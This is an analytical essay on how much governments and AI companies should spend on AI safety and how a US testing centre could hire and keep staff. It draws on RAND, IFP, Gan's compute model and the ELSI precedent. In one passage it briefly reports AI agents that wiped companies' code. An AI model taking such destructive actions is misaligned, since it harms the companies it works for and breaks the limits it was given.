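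RAND, the research institute that defined the security levels in the FAS memo, published such a study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, in March 2026. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the study examines whether the investment "could be justified across various plausible assumptions" about AI's risks, benefits and costs. RAND describes an earlier report, from October 2025, on preventing and responding to AI disasters as similarly examining "what must be true" for the benefits to justify the costs.

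If AI accidents and misuse would otherwise cost the country $10 billion a year, a ten-year programme costing $1 billion a year has to prevent 10% of the damage to break even. If the damage would be $50 billion a year, the programme has to prevent 2%. If it would be only $1 billion a year, the programme has to prevent all of it, and Congress should turn it down unless it brings other benefits. Research also takes time, and if it produces nothing useful for the first five years, the programme has to prevent twice as much damage a year in the remaining five.

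Safer AI could also be worth more because more people would use it. A billion-dollar programme would break even, without preventing any accidents, if more reliable AI raised US GDP by about 0.003%. This benefit is the easiest to claim, but it may be the hardest to trace to public research, since companies already have good commercial reasons to make their products reliable.

The case for spending does not depend on a catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of economic life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to react. Jackson lists early cases, including agents that wiped companies' code and AI tools that disrupted commercial services. His earlier RAND study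 with David Frelinger used cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to outline possible AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. Each would be far smaller than a national catastrophe, but enough of them would cancel out much of the gain from AI.

Insurers could help estimate the expected losses from such scenarios. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would still involve guesswork. But insurers lose money if they guess too low and lose customers if they guess too high, so they have a stronger incentive to be accurate than most people who estimate AI risk.

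The share of the harm that a programme would prevent is harder to estimate. The government should count only what its programme adds to companies' own efforts. When AISI finds a newer model harder to jailbreak, for example, the institute may deserve part of the credit, but the developers have their own safety teams, and the test can't separate the two contributions. Break-even analysis doesn't solve this problem, but it does show the smallest share that would justify the spending, which a sceptic would have to argue the programme won't reach.

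### Why 1% of GDP and $84 million are both serious answers

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. IFP estimates that a well-equipped US centre would need at least $84 million, about 1/3,700 of that amount. The two figures measure different things, so a government could accept both.

Jones's figure covers everything anyone gives up to reduce the risk, including companies' own safety research, security for their data centres, vaccines against engineered diseases, software repairs in hospitals and power stations, and the income a country loses if it delays a dangerous product. His Covid comparison also counts losses of this kind, since most of the 4% of GDP was lost output rather than government spending. The $84 million, by contrast, funds only one office. Britain's October 2026 package is a small example of the difference, because most of its security money went to things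 other than AISI.

A centre's budget also can't be a fixed fraction of the total worth spending to reduce the risk. If the risk doubled, a government might want twice as many vaccines or guarded data centres, but it wouldn't need twice as many tests of the same model.

The value of life gives a rough test of whether the centre is worth funding. There are about 340 million Americans, so if each life is valued at $10 million, spending $84 million is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of everyone's death by at least 1 in 40 million. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. At that rate, $84 million would cut the risk by about 1 in 100 million, so the centre would need to be about two and a half times as effective to justify the spending. The first $84 million for testing would probably do more good per dollar than a $31 trillion programme,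 which would have to pay for many poor ideas after the good ones ran out.

This test is too easy to pass, however. Nobody could detect a change of 1 in 40 million, and the sponsors of almost any programme with some link to human survival could claim one. A stricter test is whether the centre would prevent enough ordinary losses to cover its cost. It would break even if it prevented one $840 million incident every ten years. A single warning that led companies to fix a widespread software flaw in time might achieve that, and officials could check afterwards whether the warning had made a difference.

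### Can research absorb the money?

Even if $310 billion a year were worth spending, a government could not put it into research quickly. At IFP's cost of $456,000 per employee, the money would pay for about 680,000 people, while AISI has a little over 100 technical staff. In the short run, much of a sudden increase would go to higher salaries for researchers already in the field, and the rest to weaker projects. A centre's budget that started at $84 million and doubled every year would take twelve years to reach $310 billion, which is longer than the time before the catastrophe in Jones's baseline.

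The limits may also appear at much smaller sums. NIST did not commit all of its AI money in fiscal 2025. The Paris Peace Forum heard complaints about poorly qualified grant reviewers, a problem more money would not fix without more people able to judge the work.

In Jones's model, the share of the risk removed depends on the total spent, not on how fast it is spent, so a dollar does as much good in a rushed first year as in a well-planned fifth year. Shortening the deadline from ten years to five slightly raises the best yearly level of spending in his table, from 15.8% to 16.9% of GDP. In practice, a shorter deadline would also make the money less effective, because training people and designing buildings take years. If that effect were strong enough, the best level would fall.

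Much of the money could go to work other than research. Nevo estimates that secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Large sums could also be spent on repairing old software in hospitals, water companies and local government, using skills that already exist. These projects have their own delays, but they don't compete with research for the same few hundred specialists. A country can also reduce risk by postponing the release of a dangerous model, which doesn't require a research programme. Covid showed that people can give up several percent of GDP within weeks when they are frightened enough.

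AI may loosen the limit on spending, because a team that uses agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do can spend far more without hiring anyone. It is less clear how much the extra spending would reduce the risk. The number of people who can check the agents' work probably limits useful spending more than the supply of computers does.

Governments can also raise the limit by spending early on training, on shared testing software such as AISI's Inspect, and on grants long enough for a university group to hire. Funding set as a fixed share of AI research budgets would at least grow with the field. These steps would not bring a centre near $310 billion, but they would make the next increase easier to use. The objection therefore rules out jumping straight to the sums in Jones's model, but it is much weaker against moving from $10 million to $84 million over two or three years, since AISI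 already has a budget of about that size.

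## What share of AI research budgets should go to safety and security?

Nobody has shown that any particular share is right. The best-known proposal is a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets, while the best recent figure from a leading company is about 6% of its research computing. A share rule spares governments and companies from working out what the research will cost, but the result depends on what they count as safety. Under different definitions, the same use of one company's computing can count as 6% or 33% safety.

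### The call for a third

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public research funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They also argued that several of the problems need research breakthroughs and will not disappear as models grow. For example, people cannot reliably check work that is too complex for them to follow, and engineers cannot yet interpret a model's internal workings well enough to identify its objectives. Since such research takes years, they wanted it to start well before the most dangerous systems arrive.

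These are good reasons for a large increase, but they don't show that the share should be one third rather than a fifth or a half. The article gives no calculation for the fraction, only the idea that safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding. Models of socially optimal spending, such as Growiec and Prettner's, don't provide that calculation either.

The rule gives odd results when applied to public funders. A third of NIST's $55 million for AI in 2026 is about $18 million, far less than the $84 million that IFP thinks the US centre needs. The National Science Foundation says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI, so a third would be over $230 million. The foundation's dedicated safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had about $20 million in total. The rule would therefore give too little to a testing centre with many duties, and might give university researchers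 more than they could use well at first. A university that reserved a third of its AI doctoral places for safety and security would face a similar problem, because it would need enough qualified supervisors.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

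The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing doubled every year and the team kept using a fifth of the 2023 amount, the team's share would fall from 20% to about 1% after four years. The announcement also did not specify whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end, or who would check that OpenAI kept the pledge.

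The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI kept doing safety research after the team ended. A company that wants to reserve a share of its computing power for safety has to specify who gets the chips when another team needs them for a product launch.

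### What companies spend now

Few companies publish the share of their research that goes to safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed letting the public see how AI companies divide their computing, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). R&D driven by AI took about 12%.

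Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the figure covers one week and relies on "best-effort" labels. It also excludes the computing that serves customers. Gan collects estimates that R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and about three-quarters of OpenAI's in 2024 and half in 2025. If R&D takes 60–75% of a company's computing, 6% of R&D is about 4% of the total.

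A small share of a large AI budget is still a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If 60% of that went to R&D and 6% of the R&D was for safety, the company spent about $200 million on computing for safety in three months, more than twice AISI's budget for the whole of 2025/26. If a third of the R&D had been for safety, the figure would have been $1.1 billion.

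Computing is only part of a research budget, and some safety work depends more on staff than on chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, but could not separate out staff costs. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the company's research budget, including pay, goes to safety.

Publications are easier to count but harder to interpret. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's list of publications, then used a language model to classify each as safety work or not from its title. The safety share had been falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind.

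The method has serious faults, several of which Finke acknowledges. It gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. A reader pointed out that it missed posts Anthropic publishes only on its separate alignment site, which could explain part of the fall. Another objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models stronger. That inflates every company's safety share, while DeepMind's many papers on other sciences lower its share. The computing figure is a better guide to what a company is doing, even though it covers only one company for one week.

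### The Human Genome Project's 5%

The main precedent for a fixed share comes from genetics. In 1988 James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, took charge of genome research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He announced that part of the budget would go to studying the ethical and social effects of that work. Many people feared that insurers and employers would use genetic tests to turn away anyone likely to fall ill.

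The programme began in 1990 under the name ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. NIH reserved 3% of its genome budget at first and later 5%, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Energy Department, which ran the other part of the American project, set aside about 3%. The project cost the United States about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, so 3–5% comes to between $80 million and $135 million, more than any government had spent on bioethics before.

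Most of the money went as grants to university researchers, who produced books, teaching materials, legal studies, surveys and some work that doctors could use directly. One group of projects tried out ways to offer people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene and explain the result, and an NIH expert panel drew on that research in 1997. The programme also had a policy working group, which helped write recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance in 1995, a year before Congress put some limits on the practice. A task force set up by the working group called for better oversight of genetic tests, and the health secretary then created an advisory committee on genetic testing.

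Official reviewers thought the programme was better at research than at policy. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations complained that it had no way of turning findings into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. In 1996 a committee appointed by NIH and the Energy Department to evaluate the programme reported that the working group's job was too broad for its authority and resources. The committee recommended giving the policy work to a body closer to the health secretary. The working group's chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, had resigned that year, and the agencies disbanded the group soon afterwards.

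Critics blamed the programme's design. It belonged to the agencies whose project it studied, and they had little reason to welcome findings that might slow the project down. Reviewers chose grants for their academic merit, so researchers wrote for journals, and no official had to respond to what they found. In her memoir *The Clone Age*, Andrews recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. Congress did not pass a broad law against genetic discrimination until 2008, five years after the project ended, and the law does not cover life insurance. Supporters can reply that the law drew on years of ELSI research, but nobody can say whether it would have passed without that research.

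This record is less discouraging for AI than it looks, because ELSI researchers mostly needed a legislature or an agency to act on their findings, while an engineer who finds a better way to detect deception in a model can use it without a new law. The record is more relevant to research on dangerous capabilities and misuse, where somebody has to decide whether to delay a release, and reserving 5% of a budget for that research does not give the researchers any say in the decision.

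In the genome project, a laboratory could not easily count its ordinary gene sequencing towards the 5%, because NIH advertised ELSI grants separately and mostly paid outsiders. AI companies would face the problem of keeping ordinary research out of the safety share.

### Who gives up the computing?

Extra computing for safety has to come from another use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research (work to make models stronger). Gan's model covers one company for 18 months, from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms the top human experts. At the start, half of the company's computing goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing doubles every six months.

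The chance of a catastrophe in any month, if none has happened yet, is:

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is how capable the AI is, *h* is the danger of operating a system at that level for a month, and *k* is the danger of each further step up in capability, so it is multiplied by the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. More computing for safety makes *S* grow faster, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth, partly because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated computing.

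If the company takes the computing from customers, they get less service but progress continues on schedule. If it takes the computing from capability research, progress slows. That gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the company also operates dangerous systems for longer. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research will no longer need once the 18 months of work are done.

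The choice depends on what share of the company's computing its customers could use at that point. Under Gan's main assumptions, the threshold is 63.5%. Above it, delay is expensive, and taking the extra computing for safety from customers costs less than taking it from capability research. Below it, capability research should give up some computing as well.

The threshold depends heavily on how much customers are assumed to value extra computing. It rises to 240% if they value it much less once they have plenty, so capability research should always contribute, and falls to 43% if they value it almost as much as before. The answer also changes if more than 64% of computing goes to research at the start. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for research, internal use and free users. Gan concludes from these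 figures that the extra safety computing should come from slowing capability research. That is plausible, but the 73% includes free users, so research's share could be below 64%.

In the model, more safety computing, paid for by customers and concentrated in the early months, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Both starting risks are assumptions, not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% is a lower alternative.

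Gan also had to assume a productivity for safety research, and chose one at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The large reduction follows from that assumption. If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the dangers stayed the same, the risk would start at 98%, and a fixed safety share at the same cost to customers would lower it only to 97%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and it leaves out how rivals would respond.

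The results on timing are more useful for judging share rules. In the 75% case, using a constant 14.8% of all computing for safety lowers the risk to 57.7%. With the same loss of service to customers, the company could lower the risk to 52.1% by using 25.8% for safety for about the first 12 months and then returning to 5%. Early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less when computing is diverted early because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. As a share of research computing alone, that plan starts at 34% and drops to 9%. The 34% is close to the one-third proposal only by coincidence, because it depends on how much service Gan allows customers to lose.

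### One budget, three shares

A fixed share, such as a third, is easy to remember, and a legislator can ask a company for its figure without understanding the research. Funding set this way also grows with the field. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, so a fixed share of it would have quadrupled too, while AISI was facing a frozen budget.

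The weakness of a safety share is that it depends on how safety is defined. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might report its computing. Capabilities R&D takes 64%, serving customers 21%, R&D that does little for capabilities 4%, and classifiers that monitor for misuse 4%, while 7% is idle. The next table shows three ways to calculate the company's safety share.

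| What counts as safety | Safety computing | Safety plus other R&D | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only R&D that does little for capabilities | 4 | 68 | 6% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8 | 72 | 11% |
| The same, plus a quarter of capabilities R&D | 24 | 72 | 33% |

The last row assumes that the company reclassifies a quarter of its capabilities work as safety work because it also makes models more reliable or better at following instructions. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both less harmful and much more useful, so a company could honestly call it safety or capabilities work. Even the narrow count may be too high, because some of the R&D that does little for capabilities could be ordinary product work.

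Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capabilities research, and warn that people can misclassify work without intending to deceive. They want companies to log every computing job, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an outside auditor check a random sample of projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards counting work as capabilities research, because companies will adjust or reframe their projects to escape a limit.

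Both proposals are designed to limit capabilities research, and such a limit is easier to enforce than a minimum for safety. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, an auditor could tell whether capabilities research had fallen from 64% to 20%. But the error would be larger than the 4% that counts as safety under the narrow definition, so the auditor could not tell whether a company had met a small minimum. A strict definition would also discourage work that improves both safety and capability, some of which is worth doing.

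This overlap also matters in Gan's model. A regulator who sets a fixed rule without knowing how productive safety research will be loses at most 0.15 percentage points of risk reduction, compared with one who knows. The loss can reach 5.9 points when the regulator doesn't know whether safety work also speeds up capabilities.

No binding American rule currently sets a share. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers monitoring, internal controls and audits, but Gan notes that it does not reserve any computing for safety research. IFP suggests that if automated AI research passed a set danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the risky work into either safety and resilience or wider use of existing AI. A company could therefore comply by serving more customers, without doing any extra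 safety research.

A share rule suits public research funders best. They can advertise safety grants separately, as NIH did for ELSI, and have reviewers reject proposals that are safety research in name only. They could start with a modest share and raise it as the number of good proposals grows. Companies should publish their shares, using a common definition and an outside audit, before any government sets a minimum. Governments should still base a testing centre's budget on the tasks it has to do, rather than on a share of research spending.

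## Can governments hire and keep the staff?

Governments can hire good AI researchers for far less than companies pay them, and AISI has more than tripled its technical staff by doing so. The United States has had more trouble keeping people. Its centre had three leaders between April and July 2026 and still had no permanent one in November. Low pay drives some people away, but so do slow security clearances and political interference, which a bigger budget would not fix.

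### Who works there now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, according to its *About* page. An older AISI page listed "over 30" technical staff. The senior staff are technically strong and well connected. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI and used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

The US centre is much smaller than AISI, which has more than three times its staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. That suggests the centre has perhaps 30 to 40 people. Its base budget of $11 million would cover a similar number, 31, at IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 each. NIST counts posts only for its AI programme as a whole, which had 81 in 2025 and 93 in 2026, and would have 127 if Congress approved the 2027 request.

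The 34 extra posts in that request show which skills the centre thinks it lacks. Fourteen are for AI researchers, research engineers and evaluation scientists. Fifteen are for other technical staff, including three computer scientists, three IT specialists and two specialists in cyberattacks. The last five are for managers and administrators. None of the job titles mentions biology or chemistry, although NIST has separately advertised a post at the centre evaluating biological AI models.

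### A team of 120

The FAS memo gives a range for each function's share of staff at a larger centre, but the midpoints of those ranges add up to 110%. The range for technical research is 40–60%, but its share can't exceed 50% because the other three functions together need at least half of the staff. The table uses shares that fit the ranges and add up to 100%.

| Function | FAS range | Share used here | People | Main work |
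|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 40–60% | 45% | 54 | Evaluations, alignment, interpretability |
| Security operations | 25–35% | 25% | 30 | Mock attacks, misuse tests, guarding the centre's own systems |
| Policy and strategy | 10–15% | 12.5% | 15 | Leadership, risk assessment, work with other agencies and governments |
| Support | 15–20% | 17.5% | 21 | Law, purchasing, running the computers, administration |

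The centre would have to compete with AI and cybersecurity companies for most of the 84 people in the first two rows. The other 36 are easier to find, because governments already employ many lawyers, analysts and purchasing staff. These roles make up 30% of this team but only 15% of the posts NIST wants to add, partly because NIST already has lawyers and a personnel office. The centre would need its own if Congress made it a separate agency.

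### The pay gap

The $195,200 salary in IFP's cost model is the top of GS-15, the highest grade on the General Schedule, which covers most American civil servants. NIST uses its own, broader pay bands, but the centre's advertised salaries stop at about the same level. A February 2026 listing for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* at the centre offered $121,785 to $197,200.

AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000. About half of the top package was a technical allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. The allowance is a simple way to pay specialists more without promoting them to management. But £145,000 is still only about $195,000 at October 2026 exchange rates, almost exactly the American ceiling.

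| Post | Advertised or planned pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, 31 of the 34 proposed posts | $143,913 or $169,279 | Fiscal 2027 request |
| US centre, member of technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | 2025 |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 plus shares | December 2025 |

OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the company's work on dangerous capabilities, so the post is a fair comparison for a government centre's most senior technical staff but not for a typical evaluator. Less senior jobs also pay well. Anthropic advertised several research engineering posts in 2025 at more than $300,000 before shares. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, calls $250,000 "a fraction" of what industry offers even to median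 AI talent.

The 34 posts NIST requested have an average salary of about $146,000, a quarter less than the figure in IFP's cost model. IFP argues that the centre has to pay its scientists and engineers at least GS-15 rates, and its senior researchers and team leaders more, but NIST's plan would do neither. Even if Congress approves every post, the centre could be unable to fill the most important ones.

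### Ways round the ordinary rules

Direct hire lets an agency skip much of the usual competition when candidates are scarce. Officials do not rank applicants or give preference to military veterans, and the hiring manager can choose anyone who meets the minimum requirements. NIST used direct hire for a cyber specialist at the centre.

Those requirements still exclude many good candidates. Applicants for the cyber post need a degree in computer science, or another degree with enough mathematics, statistics and computing, so a self-taught hacker without one can't apply. They also need a current top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence. Somebody with a secure job at an AI company might reasonably decline the post because of its terms. The appointment can last up to four years, but NIST may make the first year a trial, after which the job ends unless officials certify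 in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest.

Direct hire also does not raise pay. To offer higher salaries, IFP and FAS suggest using two federal categories of senior technical job, ST (scientific and professional) and SL (senior level), which paid up to about $225,000 in 2025 and do not require managing anyone. IFP also suggests the excepted service, a group of federal jobs outside the standard competitive process, for which agencies have more freedom over hiring and sometimes over pay. FAS would add bonuses for staff who stay.

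The centre can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit organisation can lend an employee to a federal agency, usually for two years and at most four. The employee keeps their existing salary and a job to return to, and the agency can reimburse the lender for some or all of the cost. Companies can't lend staff this way. Other federal agencies can second employees to the centre, sometimes free of charge. IFP rightly describes both arrangements as stopgaps, because the lender eventually wants its people back.

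Fellowships suit people earlier in their careers. NIST already pays for researchers at universities through its Professional Research Experience Program, and in August 2026 it offered a post on AI and cybersecurity (NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026)). IFP wants Congress to create a NIST foundation that could raise money from companies and charities for a much larger fellowship programme. These fellowships would avoid the limits of the government pay scale, but companies might then be paying the people who test their models.

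Besides pay, citizenship and location requirements can make hiring harder. The centre requires US citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco, according to Longterm Wiki's account of its careers information. The San Francisco office makes sense because many of the best candidates already live nearby. The citizenship rule is understandable for classified work, but it excludes many AI researchers working in America. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its staff come from "around the world".

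### The cap of 15 experts

The most generous pay in any of these bills is for "critical technical experts". A June 2026 draft of H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 of them without following the usual rules on appointments, job grades and pay. Their salaries could match the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000.

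The draft's wording may make the cap stricter than its sponsors intended. The cap limits appointments "under this subsection", but the same subsection lets the secretary hire the centre's ordinary staff, so read literally, the cap would apply to the whole centre. This is probably a drafting error, and Congress could fix it by changing "subsection" to "paragraph".

Roll Call reports that Obernolte withdrew his amendment to remove the cap after admitting that the right number was not yet clear. Fifteen experts would be about an eighth of a 120-person centre, and fewer than one in five of its research and security staff.

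Without a cap, a secretary could use the power to pay favoured officials more, and other NIST scientists might resent earning $100,000 less than a colleague. But the cap saves little money. Paying 15 people $290,000 instead of $197,200 would cost about an extra $1.4 million a year before benefits. Paying all 84 research and security staff at the higher rate would cost about an extra $7.8 million, less than a tenth of IFP's $84 million budget. Congress could replace the fixed number with a share of the centre's technical posts and require the secretary to publish how many experts the centre employs and what they earn.

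NIST as a whole already has a similar power, but it expires in 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would extend it by two years. A Senate bill would extend it through 2035, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader House draft would also let the centre itself pay experts more than the normal limits allow. If none of these bills passes in time, NIST will lose its best recruiting tool just as it tries to fill the new posts.

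### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

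It had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had "experienced departures" and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had also asked officials at the centre to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the centre has 30 to 40 staff, those three are nearly a tenth of them.

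Some people told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the technology industry. Both could happen, but the immediate problem for recruitment is that applicants can't know who will run the centre or whether the job will still involve published research.

The wider agency, NIST, has also been shrinking. Posts in its research account fell 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while posts in its AI programme rose by 12. These figures count posts, so they do not show how many people left, but they do show that NIST protected AI while cutting other fields, including some that the centre's tests depend on.

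NIST's figures also give a rough idea of its vacancies. In 2025 its AI programme had 81 posts but 67 full-time equivalents of work, a gap of 17%. The quantum and biotechnology programmes had the same gap, so the figure does not show that AI researchers are unusually hard to hire. NIST may have applied one agency-wide rate to every programme.

### Clearances and turnover

A top-secret clearance often takes many months because investigators check the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past. Good candidates with other offers will not wait indefinitely. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

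The US centre's cyber job advert avoids the delay of security clearance by accepting only people who already have it. This favours applicants from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and defence contractors over those from AI companies, few of whom will have needed clearance. It would be better to let new recruits start work on downloadable models while investigators finish their checks. The centre has enough unclassified work to keep them busy.

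Delays in hiring do more damage when staff leave quickly. If people stay for *s* years on average and each vacancy takes *v* years to fill, the share of posts empty at any time is:

*v* / (*s* + *v*)

If people stay for two years and vacancies last six months, a fifth of the posts will be empty at any time, or 24 in a centre of 120. If people stayed for four years, only about 13 would be empty. Cutting vacancies to three months would have the same effect, and might be easier than persuading people to turn down industry salaries for another two years. But longer stays would also mean that the centre had about half as many people to recruit each year, and that fewer of its staff were still learning how the tests work.

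These stays and delays are only examples, because ABC News gives no number for the American departures and AISI's staff page gives no turnover rate. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report to Congress on gaps in the centre's staff, with recommendations for recruiting and keeping people. Congress could make that report more useful by asking how many people left, how long they had stayed and how many went to companies whose models the centre tests. AISI could publish the same figures.

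### Testing a former employer, or a future one

The people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. Several of AISI's leaders have worked at such companies, and so has Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and was head of AI safety at the US centre when Transformer's article appeared in mid-2026. A ban on hiring from industry would leave both centres much weaker. But a tester hired from industry may hold shares in a former employer, go easy on old colleagues or hope to return.

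American conflict-of-interest rules deal best with financial conflicts. Federal law bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, including the value of their shares, or the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. New employees must generally stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year unless their agency gives permission. NIST requires its cyber recruits to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and then every year. The public can't see these forms, so it has to rely on NIST's ethics officials to spot a problem.

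These rules are a serious problem for a small centre. If three of its ten best evaluators came from OpenAI and could not test OpenAI's models for a year, only seven would be available for any model the company released in that time. The centre could reduce the problem by hiring from several companies and by pairing former insiders with academics. Recruits could also sell their shares, though those who leave a company before they fully own their shares may lose a large sum.

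The rules are weaker once people leave. A former federal employee is permanently barred from representing a company before the government on a specific case he or she worked on, but can usually join the company and advise it privately. A former tester may know the centre's secret test questions and the weaknesses of rival companies' unreleased models. The law forbids disclosing trade secrets, but it is hard to tell when an engineer is using remembered ones. Britain's business appointment rules let the government delay a departing official's new job or attach conditions to it.

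A long waiting period would discourage people from joining. A tester who had to wait six months before taking the $555,000 salary at OpenAI would lose about $278,000, more than a year's pay at the top of the US centre's range. The government could pay departing testers their usual salary for those six months, which would cost at most about $99,000 each. That is reasonable to protect a test that took months to build, but only for the few staff who know the most sensitive material.

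Fellows and borrowed staff need similar rules because someone else pays them. MeriTalk reports that the Senate bill would require audits of the temporary fellows at NIST. A NIST foundation could go further by pooling its donations, so that no fellow depends on one company, and by barring fellows from testing any donor's models.

Burns was removed, although the ordinary remedy for a conflict of interest would have been to keep him out of decisions about Anthropic. If the White House removes people because it dislikes their former employer, researchers from that company will stop applying, and the centre will lose people with inside knowledge of some of the strongest models.

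### Can the mission make up for the pay?

Government work offers things that higher pay can't easily match. AISI's staff test models from several competing companies before release, which no company's own researchers can do, and ministers act on the results. Beaumont describes his colleagues as people who have "answered the call". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI's growth from about 30 technical staff to more than 100, despite much lower pay, suggests that he is largely right. The growth does not show how many strong candidates turned AISI down, or whether its senior people will stay once they have established their reputations.

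The US centre has also attracted strong staff. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the centre's technical talent as some of the best in Washington. But the centre's appeal depends on staff seeing their work make a difference. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found. The US centre had only a marginal role in the government's decisions on whether to release those models. Researchers who take a large pay cut to protect the public have little reason to stay if they are left out of the decisions and forbidden to publish.

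Higher pay would help Britain more reliably than the United States. AISI's staff already have access and influence, so salary is more likely to decide whether they stay. In the United States, a permanent director and a clear right to publish would probably help recruitment more than another $50,000 per person, and would cost almost nothing.

### Will AI agents replace some of the staff?

AI agents can already write test software and sort through records of what a model did, so a centre may need fewer people for each evaluation. They are less useful for supervising volunteers in an uplift study, negotiating with a company's lawyers or briefing a minister. Using a company's agent to judge that company's next model also creates a conflict of interest, so a centre would need agents from several developers.

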